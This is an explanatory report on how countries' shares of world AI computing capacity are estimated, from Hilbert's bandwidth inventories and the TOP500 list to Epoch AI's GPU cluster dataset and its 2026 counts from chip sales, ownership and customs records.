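# How AI Computing Capacity Is Distributed Across Countries

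## What a national share of computing capacity means, and how it was first measured

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, and China is a distant second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study with the research institute Epoch AI, put their shares at 75% and 15%. Counts made in 2026 from chip sales and customs records put them near 72% and 10%.

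Governments care about these numbers because AI developers need ever more computation. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computation used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. But companies own most of the hardware and disclose little about it, and governments lack full data even on the hardware within their own borders. Every national share is therefore an estimate, and it depends on which chips the estimator counted, which unit they used, and how they decided which country a chip belongs to.

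### Chips and units

An AI chip is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, the multiplication of large tables of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally hardware for video games), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. To decide which chips count, Pilz and colleagues start from an existing catalogue of machine-learning hardware. For a chip outside the catalogue, they look for number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory, and evidence that somebody trained a notable model on it.

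Computing capacity is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of numbers with fractional parts that a machine can do each second. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18. The figure means little without the precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Scientific simulation generally needs 64 bits, while AI work can use 16 or 8, and sometimes 4 for running a trained model. Chips that support lower precisions do more operations per second at them, so one chip has several FLOP/s ratings.

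To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing their performance by that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Pilz and colleagues put one H100 at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The US supercomputer Summit, with 27,648 older Nvidia chips and a 16-bit rating of 3.46 × 10^18, therefore counts as only 3,492 H100-equivalents. They warn that the measure is not standardised, and they use two versions themselves, one based on 16-bit performance and the other on the best rate at 8, 16 or 32 bits. The choice of version can roughly halve a chip's count. For example, the H100 roughly doubles its speed at 8 bits, so a chip that runs half as fast as an H100 at 16 bits and gains nothing from 8-bit numbers counts as half an H100 in the first version and about a quarter in the second.

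All these ratings are theoretical peaks, which real work never reaches. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, has a 64-bit peak of 2.736 exaflop/s and reached 2.198 exaflop/s on a standard test, about 80% of its peak. The US machine Aurora reached 51% of its peak on the same test, according to the results in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). On a harder test that imitates the irregular data access of real applications, LineShine reached less than 1% of its peak. Estimators still use peaks because they can look them up for every chip but can't observe what fraction each chip reaches in use. A national share based on peaks is therefore accurate only to the extent that chips in different countries reach similar fractions of their peaks.

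A share can also describe the installed stock of chips or the additions in one year, and in a fast-growing field the two figures quickly diverge. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips linked on one site, which they call AI supercomputers) doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Suppose world capacity doubles in a year and a country with 20% of the old stock gets 4% of the new chips. Its share of the stock drops to 12% even though it has lost no chips.

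### Which country a chip counts for

A US cloud company might own an AI chip in a Malaysian data centre and rent it to a Chinese firm over the internet. The chip counts towards Malaysia's share if capacity is assigned by location, the United States' share if it is assigned by ownership, and China's share if it is assigned by use.

Whether to measure a country's share by location, ownership or use depends on the question. A chip's location affects which government can inspect it or cut off its power, and its ownership affects whose managers decide who may rent it. Estimating how much computation Chinese developers have for training models requires the share by use, which is the hardest to get because rental contracts are private. The 75% figure from Pilz and colleagues is a share by location. They note that location does not settle who uses a machine, because customers can reach many of these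 systems remotely.

### Hilbert's inventories of devices and bandwidth

The basic method of counting capacity is older than the interest in AI chips. Martin Hilbert, a researcher now at the University of California, Davis, developed it to study the digital divide, the gap between those who have access to digital technology and those who don't. Other researchers mostly counted devices or subscriptions. In *Technological information inequality as an incessantly moving target* (2014), Hilbert objected that such counts hide enormous differences in performance. In 2011, about 86% of people had at least a phone that could send text messages, at about 14 kilobits per second (kbps), while the average inhabitant of a developed country had nearly 4,000 kbps. A count of connected people treats both the same. Similarly, in 2010 Croatia had almost twice as many telecom subscribers as Slovakia but about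 the same capacity per head.

His remedy was to multiply and add. For each type of device *t*, take the number installed, *N*, and the average performance of one device, *P*:

capacity = Σ (*N*ₜ × *P*ₜ)

The formula is simple, but collecting the data for it is laborious. Hilbert drew on more than 1,100 sources, including international organisations, private research firms, and manufacturers' sales figures and product specifications. He covered 49 technologies for storing, transmitting and computing information, and split them into 261 subtypes to avoid averaging slow old devices with fast new ones.

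The results for computation are world totals. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, found that general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, doubling about every 18 months. The Kurzweil Library's notice of their study, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), gives the 2007 level as 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. In the 2014 paper, Hilbert used the computation data again, but only to compare devices. He measured inequality among them with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all have the same capacity) to 1 (one has all of it), and found that a small group of powerful machines held a growing share of the total.

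He compared countries by their telecommunications rather than dividing computation among them, reasoning that people can use distant computers as long as they have the bandwidth to reach them. In the terms of the Malaysian example, he cared more about use than location.

Hilbert's world totals also can't be converted into numbers of AI chips. At face value, his 2007 total for general-purpose computers, 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, is what about 6,500 H100s can do. The US company xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 AI chips of that class by March 2025, which would put about thirty times the world's 2007 general-purpose capacity on a single site. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because Hilbert counted instructions, which may do no more than move a number from one place to another, whereas an AI chip's rating counts low-precision multiplications and additions. His total also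 covers the six most popular kinds of general-purpose computer, wherever they were, and nobody could have put all those machines to work on one problem, as the operator of a GPU cluster can with its chips.

The national shares in Hilbert's work are shares of bandwidth. *The bad news is that the digital access divide is here* (Hilbert, 2016) covers 172 countries from 1986 to 2014. Hilbert began with the number of fixed and mobile subscriptions in each country by type of connection, mostly from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. He then assigned each type a speed. For older technologies he used standard values, such as 64 kbps for a digital telephone line. Broadband speeds vary too much for that, so he used the results of online speed tests that users ran themselves, which were available for each country from 2008. He also adjusted for improvements in compression, which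 let software pack more information into the same number of bits, by expressing every year's figure in optimally compressed bits, much as an economist adjusts prices for inflation.

The resulting figure measures potential capacity, like the peak rating of a chip. Hilbert cites earlier work in which average users used their full bandwidth for about nine minutes a day, and he notes that the network would collapse if everyone did so at once. The gap between potential and actual use doesn't distort comparisons between countries as long as people everywhere use their connections with similar intensity, which Hilbert concedes is not quite the case.

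The divide was closing fast when measured by subscriptions, but it rose and fell when measured by bandwidth. In 2000, the average person in a high-income country had 50 kbps of bandwidth, 10 times the average of 5 kbps in the rest of the world. The ratio rose to 18 in 2007 and then fell to 6 in 2014. The absolute gap kept growing, from 45 kbps to more than 15,000 kbps. Hilbert observes that subscriptions follow population while bandwidth follows income.

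The ranking of countries changed more than the degree of concentration. In 1986 the United States, Japan, France and Germany together had more than half of the world's bandwidth. China had 7% in 1996, overtook the United States in 2011, and by 2014 had 28% or 29% (the paper's text and abstract differ slightly), compared with 13% for the United States. Three countries together had half of the total that year, and ten had 70% to 75%. *Digital Data Divide Database* (Hilbert, 2020) later extended the series to 2017 for 168 countries.

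A country's standing in one kind of digital infrastructure is poor evidence of its standing in another. In 2014 China had about twice the bandwidth of the United States, but a decade later the United States had about five times China's AI computing capacity.

### Does each new technology reopen the divide?

Hilbert concluded from the ups and downs in the divide that it reopens with each innovation, because a new technology never reaches everyone at once. It spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and in few places, then fast, then slowly again as the last users join.

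Broadband fits this well. The share of high-income countries in world bandwidth rose from 72% in 2001 to 82% in 2007, while broadband was new, and fell back to 72% by 2011. Mobile phones fit less well. By the measure in Hilbert's 2014 paper, inequality between countries fell between 1986 and 1995, as mobile phones began to spread. The gap between rich countries and the rest also kept shrinking when faster mobile networks arrived in the early 2010s. The one clear widening peaks in 2007, right before the speed tests begin, so some of the reversal may come from the change of source. The data support the weaker claim that the divide widens when a new technology is much faster than the old one and rich countries get it first.

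AI chips meet both conditions, and the first half of the cycle seems to be repeating. Pilz and colleagues observe that Britain, Germany and Japan, all once prominent in supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI computing. The second half is much less certain to follow. Hilbert found that people stop at two or three subscriptions each, which gives latecomers a chance to catch up, at least in the number of connections. Nothing comparable limits how many AI chips a company may want. Latecomers to broadband could also buy much the same equipment as everyone else, whereas US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

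### The Top500 list

The other early measure does compare computation by country, but only in the largest machines. The Top500 list of supercomputers began in 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany, and its compilers have published a new edition every June and November since. A machine's owner runs LINPACK, a test that times how long the machine takes to solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and sends in the result. Anyone can then add up the results to get each country's share. Balci (2026) notes in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* that the list assigns each machine to its host country, even where several European states paid for it.

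Press reports often give the number of machines instead, which repeats the mistake that Hilbert found in counts of subscriptions. In November 2019 China had 227 machines on the list and the United States had 118. The American machines were much larger on average and supplied 37.8% of the list's total performance, according to the trade site CDRinfo.

A bigger weakness is that participation is voluntary. A LINPACK run ties up a costly machine and its engineers, and publishing the result gives information to competitors, so cloud companies have little reason to submit one. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only cloud company machine in the top ten of June 2026, and Colossus is not among the ten.

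Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the list in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid US sanctions, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. They kept building, and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that by November 2025 China was known to have several machines in the exaflop/s class outside the list. According to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, China's national laboratories run the test when they start up a new machine but keep the result to themselves, as does a large US centre at the University of Illinois.

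In June 2026, LineShine entered the list in first place, which Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) described as China's return after three years. All 500 machines in that edition had a combined 18.74 exaflop/s, and LineShine supplied nearly 12% of it. China's share changed by that much because one centre decided to submit one result. The November 2026 edition contained no other big Chinese system, according to TOP500 (2026). It did include a smaller new system from the state-owned operator China Telecom, with Chinese processors and accelerators. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, named it one of the most interesting new entries.

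The number of Chinese machines on the TOP500 list keeps falling. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) puts it at 30 in June 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts it at 18 in November. Only 27 machines left the list between the two editions, so nearly half of the machines that left were Chinese. The most likely reason is that old machines are dropping off the bottom and their owners are not reporting the replacements.

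Complete reporting would still leave the problem of the test itself. LINPACK suits scientific simulation, and AI work runs at much lower precision. The compilers also publish results for a second test, HPL-MxP, which solves the same kind of problem but does much of the arithmetic in shorter formats. The order of the five largest machines in June 2026 depends on which column one reads (all figures in exaflop/s, from TOP500):

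| Machine | Country | Theoretical peak, 64-bit | LINPACK, 64-bit | HPL-MxP, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.74 | 2.20 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | United States | 2.82 | 1.81 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | United States | 2.06 | 1.35 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.98 | 1.01 | 11.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.23 | 1.00 | 7.92 |

LineShine ranks first on LINPACK, second by theoretical peak, and fourth on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP, where its result is less than half of El Capitan's. It runs on ordinary processors and has no accelerators for low-precision work. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built with recent Nvidia AI chips, ranks 21st on LINPACK but seventh on HPL-MxP.

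Few owners submit results for the second test, so it cannot replace the first. Pilz and colleagues show how misleading LINPACK can be by comparing two machines. Microsoft's Eagle scores about 1.3 times as high on LINPACK as Fugaku, a Japanese machine without GPUs, but Eagle's peak performance at 8-bit precision is nearly seven times as high.

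## Epoch AI's 2025 count of GPU clusters

The Top500 list contains only machines whose owners chose to report them. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, Pilz and colleagues instead searched for machines in news articles, company announcements, research papers and existing lists. The 75% and 15% figures come from their dataset, which Epoch AI then maintained.

### How a machine got into the dataset

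A machine counts as a GPU cluster if its AI chips are on one contiguous campus and, when it began operating, its peak performance was at least 1% of the leading cluster's. The threshold rises as the leading cluster grows. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025.

Pilz and colleagues considered other ways to set a cluster's boundaries. Limiting a cluster to one building would split machines that span several buildings, and limiting it to a fixed radius would require exact locations, which they rarely had. They could also have dropped the distance limit and counted any set of chips that could train a large model together, but owners almost never publish enough about their networks to judge that.

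Epoch AI ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time from 2019 to early 2025, along with searches for each country. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 web pages found. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They also added machines from the Top500 list. The list gives the number of accelerator cores in each machine, so they divided that by the number of cores per chip to get a chip count.

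Two Chinese-speaking analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong. Their search method is secret because Chinese websites had vanished or turned into malware after earlier public reports cited them. For the same reason, the public file omits the names and links of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. Outsiders therefore can't check the Chinese entries against their sources.

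The full dataset had 825 entries. To calculate national shares, Pilz and colleagues removed:

- 99 entries outside the definition, 85 of them because they were too small
- 92 possible duplicates
- 36 that were not clearly a single cluster
- 15 whose existence was too uncertain
- 113 that were still only planned

That left 470 clusters. When a cluster had grown in stages, Epoch AI also dropped the older entry once the newer one was running, to avoid counting any chip twice.

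### The shares from 2019 to 2025

At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70% of the computing performance in the dataset and China had about 20%. China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to around 15% in March 2025, when the United States had around 75%. Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025.

Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the 2022 peak was real or an artefact of thin data. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, which later drew monthly totals from the same dataset, shows that the peak depended on very few machines. In January 2022, China had 27 exaflop/s at 16-bit precision and the United States had 28. New entries in March and April 2021 had raised China's total from 12.6 to 22.6 exaflop/s. In May 2022, the US total jumped from 39 to 66 exaflop/s, and a single government machine, Frontier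 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied more than half of the increase.

Clusters have grown since then, but countries' shares still depend on a few of them. Colossus made up over a fifth of the US total in March 2025, and without it the US share would have been about 70%. In July 2025 the US total in the Federal Reserve series rose by 273 exaflop/s, which matches the dataset's entry for Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana.

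### Why the American lead depends on the unit

The shares above are of 16-bit performance. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in H100-equivalents, which show a much larger US lead over China. The last column of this table, which is not in their paper, divides each 16-bit total by the 16-bit rate of one H100.

| March 2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents, as published | H100-equivalents, from 16-bit totals |
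|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10^20 | 850,000 | 920,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10^20 | 110,000 | 190,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 57,000 |

The United States leads China by about 5 to 1 in 16-bit FLOP/s and about 8 to 1 in published H100-equivalents. (The paper's text gives the second ratio as "almost 9 times", but its own figures work out to 7.7.) The US lead over the European Union is nearly the same in both units, at 16 to 1 and 17 to 1.

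China loses so much because the published totals use the version of the unit based on each cluster's highest known rate at 8, 16 or 32 bits. H100s keep their full count under this version, but many Chinese entries have only a 16-bit figure, so they count for half.

Two clusters in Epoch AI's file have nearly the same 16-bit peak but different ratings in H100-equivalents. Tesla's Cortex cluster in Texas has 50,000 H100s, a 16-bit peak of 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and a rating of 50,000 H100-equivalents. An anonymous Chinese system has a 16-bit peak of 5.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s but comes to about 25,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI rounds to 30,000.

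Some of those Chinese chips may gain nothing from 8-bit numbers, but a missing 8-bit figure is weak evidence that a chip lacks the capability. Epoch AI's field definitions show that only 49% of the records have an 8-bit figure, compared with 92% for 16-bit. The ratio of 5 to 1 is the more reliable of the two, but it could still make China look stronger than it is, because Chinese announcements often give a performance figure without its precision, and an 8-bit figure could be mistaken for a 16-bit one.

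### Can 10–20% of the total represent the whole?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance, but they believe the distribution is "broadly representative". This is possible because a small sample gives correct national shares if its coverage is about the same in every country.

Coverage varied widely by chip. Epoch AI's count included 20–37% of the H100s that Nvidia had made, about 18% of AMD's MI300 chips and about 12% of Nvidia's older A100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Nvidia and AMD publicise big installations to attract more customers, while Google had little reason to publicise TPUs that it used only in its own data centres. These percentages are rough, since estimates of H100 production ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 million.

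Coverage by company was just as uneven. The dataset included 43% of Meta's reported H100s, about 20% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. The paper gives Amazon's cloud business as 10% in one place and 0% in another. Among Chinese companies, the dataset included 3% of the comparable Nvidia chips reported for ByteDance and none of those reported for Tencent.

Leaving out Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips lowers the US share, while leaving out Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market lowers China's. The Google and Amazon chips belong to US companies and are probably mostly in the United States.

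For China there is a more direct check. The market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) estimates the country's total 16-bit performance, and Pilz and colleagues compared their own totals with it (in exaflop/s, at the end of each year):

| Year | GPU clusters dataset | IDC's total for China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
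| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

This coverage is much higher than the 2% for chips made for China suggests, because Chinese owners often publish a cluster's performance without naming its chips. Such a cluster counts toward the national total but not toward the total for any one chip. The true coverage may be somewhat higher still, because IDC's total presumably includes machines too small for the dataset.

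The table shows that coverage of China did not improve during 2021, so better reporting from China can't explain why its share doubled before the 2022 peak. If the peak was an artefact, it more likely came from US machines missing from the data.

Official Chinese figures only partly support IDC's total. According to the Chinese journalist Gu, IDC and the server maker Inspur put growth in 2024 at 74% and forecast 1,037 exaflop/s for 2025. The Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gives 90 exaflop/s for the end of 2024 and 788 for June 2025, without a number format for either. China's capacity can't have grown almost ninefold in six months, and 90 is less than the 146 that Pilz and colleagues had already found, so the 90 most likely refers to a higher precision than the 788. The 788 fits well with IDC's series, but a later official figure fits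 less well. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, reports 1,590 exaflop/s for the end of 2025, about 50% more than IDC had forecast.

Pilz and colleagues found no comparable total for the United States or any other country, so nobody can check those countries' coverage in the same way. However, one can calculate how much uneven coverage would change the shares by dividing each country's observed share by its coverage, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

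Suppose the dataset covers 10% of US capacity, 20% of China's and 15% of everyone else's. Dividing each share of the dataset by its coverage gives 75 / 0.10 = 750 for the United States, 15 / 0.20 = 75 for China and 10 / 0.15 = 67 for the rest of the world. The United States then has 84% of the total of 892, and China has 8%. If the dataset instead covers 20% of US capacity and 10% of China's, the three numbers are 375, 150 and 67, and the United States has 63% and China 25%.

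If coverage differed between the two countries within the range of 10–20%, China's share could change by a factor of three, but the United States would still be ahead. China would match the United States only if coverage of the United States were five times as high as coverage of China. Coverage of China's total capacity is probably not as low as the 2% figure for chips made for China. If it were, China would have had 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in March 2025, or 13 times IDC's total from three months earlier.

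The first of the two cases looks closer to the truth, because coverage of China was about 20% at the end of 2024, while the count by chip type puts coverage of the world near 11%. IDC's total for China leads to a similar result. The dataset's clusters had a total of about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so at 10–20% coverage the world had between 6 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. IDC's total of 7.25 × 10^20 FLOP/s for China is 6–12% of that. If IDC is roughly right, China's share in early 2025 was somewhat below the published 15%.

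### How others used the data

de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, used the dataset to compare the growth of computing capacity across countries. They are economists at the Federal Reserve, writing in their own name. They treat the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates, because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

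Their totals give the United States about 69% and China about 18% in July 2025. These shares differ from 75% and 15% partly because the totals include every system in the database that was in operation, without the filter. At the end of 2024 their total for China was 349 exaflop/s, compared with 146 in the filtered data. Much of the gap seems to come from the one-campus rule. Epoch AI's file contains three large Chinese entries, totaling 130 exaflop/s, that were in operation but were not single clusters (one may also be a duplicate). Excluding them makes sense in a study of machines that can train large models, but it leaves existing chips out of a count of national capacity.

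The unfiltered sum has an error in the other direction, because it appears to count the first 100,000 chips of Colossus twice. The US total in the Federal Reserve series rises by 100 exaflop/s in September 2024, when those chips started work, and by another 198 exaflop/s in February 2025, when the cluster grew to 200,000 chips. The second increase is the size of the whole enlarged cluster.

China's figure is a lower bound, but so is every country's, because each includes only the machines that somebody found. China's 18% share is therefore not necessarily too low. It may well be too high, because the 349 exaflop/s counted in China are almost half of IDC's total for the country, and no check suggests that the dataset covers the United States nearly as well.

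TRG Datacenters, a data-centre company, made a much larger mistake with the same data. Its ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, puts the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. Saudi Arabia and South Korea follow, and China is seventh with 400,000, behind France and India. The US clusters that Pilz and colleagues counted as operating in March 2025 totalled 850,000 H100-equivalents.

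The ranking counts planned sites as if they were already built. In Epoch AI's file, four entries account for almost all of the Emirati total, and all four have the status "Planned":

| Site in the United Arab Emirates | H100-equivalents | Planned for |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, phase 2 | 20 million | 2030 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2.5 million | 2029 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 250,000 | 2026 |
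| G42 and Microsoft cluster | 55,000 | 2025 |

The largest figure is a very rough estimate based on the campus's stated power supply and completion year. South Korea's 5.1 million also comes from one planned site, and half of the US total comes from a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI rated "Unlikely". China ranks so low largely because little is known about its plans, which is also why de Soyres and colleagues left it out of their chart of future capacity.

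TRG's figures for the Emirates should have raised doubts, because they imply that each of about 188,000 AI chips does the work of more than 120 H100s. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the dataset includes planned clusters and advises users to download the filtered file instead of the raw one.

Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and now refers users to a newer database of individual data centres.

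## Counts from chip sales, ownership and customs records in 2026

A count of known clusters leaves out unannounced chips. In 2026 Epoch AI instead estimated how many AI chips manufacturers had sold in total, then divided them among owners and countries. The new total includes TPUs in an unannounced Google building, which the 2025 dataset would have missed. The errors now come mostly from the division, since assigning a chip to the wrong country raises one country's share and lowers another's.

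Epoch AI published the results in online databases that it calls explorers. They cover chip sales, owners, users and imports.

### Chip sales

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At its launch, the explorer covered chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its figures are based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage.

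Nvidia publishes its revenue but no consistent breakdown by chip. Epoch AI therefore splits each quarter's revenue among chip types, guided by what Nvidia tells investors, and divides by an estimated price. For each chip type *t*:

units sold = (total revenue × share of revenue from *t*) / price of *t*

Epoch AI then multiplies the units by each chip's performance and adds up, as Hilbert did.

The split relies on a rough timeline. Sales of the H100 rose sharply in 2023 as sales of the older A100 fell, and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, followed in early to mid-2025. Chips designed for China made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales in the periods when US rules allowed them. If Epoch AI overestimated every price by 10%, all the unit counts would be about 9% too low, but national shares would stay the same. An error in the price of the China-specific chips alone would change China's share.

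Google has kept most of its TPUs for its own data centres, so their number is hard to estimate from customer revenue. Epoch AI instead tracks deliveries from Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That exceeds the combined capacity of all 470 clusters in the 2025 count, which was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents measured by 16-bit performance.

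The two methods give fairly similar world totals. Epoch AI finds that capacity sold per quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the figure of 15 million describes the end of 2025, and the stock grew at the same pace, the world had about 7.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues' coverage estimate of 10–20% implies between 6 and 12 million for that month.

A sold chip may still be in a warehouse waiting for electricity, or it may already have failed, so total sales overstate how much of the covered hardware is running. This distorts national shares only if delays and failures are more common in some countries than in others.

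### Owners and users

Epoch AI attributes the chips to owners using disclosures from Nvidia and other vendors, analysts' estimates, and press reports of large purchases. Much of the best research on chip purchases is sold privately, and Epoch AI depends on what analysts make public.

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies held just over 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* treats buyers in mainland China as one group and leaves out smuggled chips.

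Based on these figures, the US share by ownership is between 71% and about 95%. The five hyperscalers, all American, own 71%, and China has about 5%. The remaining 24% belongs partly to other US companies, such as the owner of Colossus, and partly to owners in the rest of the world.

The 71% is a share by owner, not by location, so it includes chips in the hyperscalers' data centres abroad. It is close to the 72% that Epoch AI later calculated for chips located in the United States, but only by coincidence, because the two figures cover different sets of chips. An Amazon chip in Frankfurt counts only towards the 71%, and a chip that a smaller company owns in Texas counts only towards the 72%.

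Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) also warns that ownership is a poor guide to use, because most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. Epoch AI therefore built a separate database of chip users, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The estimates start from the electrical power available to each developer, where the developer discloses it, and draw on financial filings and studies of large data centres. All five are American companies or belong to one, so the database can't be used to work out any country's share of use, including China's.

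Some chips would be hard to assign to a country even with complete data on their users. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes how US-owned data centres rent capacity to inference providers, companies that run trained models for customers. Many of these providers offer Chinese models, and at least 16 based outside China offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When a US provider runs that model for a customer in Brazil, the capacity helps DeepSeek compete, but DeepSeek does not control the chip and can't train on it.

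### From customs records to capacity

Epoch AI's imports explorer, released in October 2026, measures where computing capacity is located by combining customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI calculates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Customs records are useful here because most AI chips start out in Taiwan. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that factories there package nearly all advanced AI chips. Packaging joins the processor to its memory and makes it ready to mount on a board. Each border the chips then cross should leave a record. Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers cross no border, so Epoch AI has to add domestic production separately.

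AI hardware is difficult to pick out in customs records. Customs offices sort goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes that predates the AI boom. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reports that Nvidia classifies its HGX servers, which hold several AI chips each, under code 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30. But heading 8471 also includes laptops and tablets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

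Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia jumped in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China. The timing suggests that the additional exports were AI servers, but doesn't prove it. Where customs offices record quantities as well as values, the average price per unit is better evidence, because an AI server can cost hundreds of times as much as a laptop.

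Raw import values can be very misleading. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses code 8542.31, for processors and controllers, as a proxy for AI chips. World imports under this code came to $304 billion in 2023, with Hong Kong taking the largest share at 20.2% and the United States taking 4.9%. The code includes processors for phones, cars and household appliances, and it probably misses much of the hardware that Nvidia ships under the two codes above. Hong Kong also re-exports most of what it imports.

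To correct for such trade, an estimator has to work out what stays in the country:

chips retained = imports + domestic production − exports

Small errors in customs records can greatly change the estimate for a trading hub. If a port imports AI servers worth $10 billion and exports $9.8 billion of them, it keeps $0.2 billion. If its customs office misses $0.2 billion of the exports, the estimate of what it keeps doubles to $0.4 billion. The same error would hardly change the estimate for the United States, which keeps most of the AI hardware it imports.

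Two customs offices can also record very different amounts for the same trade. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since an exporter who breaks US rules has a reason to hide the destination and the Chinese buyer does not. Differences in how the two offices assign a shipment's origin or destination could also explain some of it. An estimate based only on Malaysia's export records would count most of these servers as being in Malaysia.

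The last step is to turn dollars into computing capacity. If servers cost $40,000 per AI chip, a shipment worth $1 billion contains 25,000 chips. That counts as 25,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, but fewer than 4,000 if they are H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The product code is the same in both cases, so the estimator has to infer the model from other evidence, such as the date, the price and what US rules allowed the buyer to import.

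The 72% is an average over a period in which the US share seems to have grown. 何 reports from the same data that 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. If the 72% covers capacity through mid-2026 and the stock doubled every nine months, the capacity added in those six months is about 37% of the total, and the US share at the end of 2025 would have been about 68%.

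The US share rose according to the customs series, the only one that uses the same method for both periods. The 72% is lower than the 75% from the 2025 cluster count, but the two figures come from different methods and the difference between them is no larger than the uncertainty in either, so it is not good evidence that the US share fell.

### Why 5% and 10% for China can both be right

The owners explorer leaves smuggled chips out of China's total, which accounts for much of the difference. In a separate report, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. If the other two-thirds, which China bought legally or made itself, were 5% of the world total, adding the smuggled chips would raise its share to about 7.5%. The world total stays the same because the explorer had already counted the smuggled chips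 under other buyers.

The estimate for smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Repeating the calculation with these limits gives China a share of 6% to 11%, so the customs estimate of about 10% is near the top of the range. The two estimates also end at different dates, and the customs figure for China leaves out chips that Chinese companies keep abroad.

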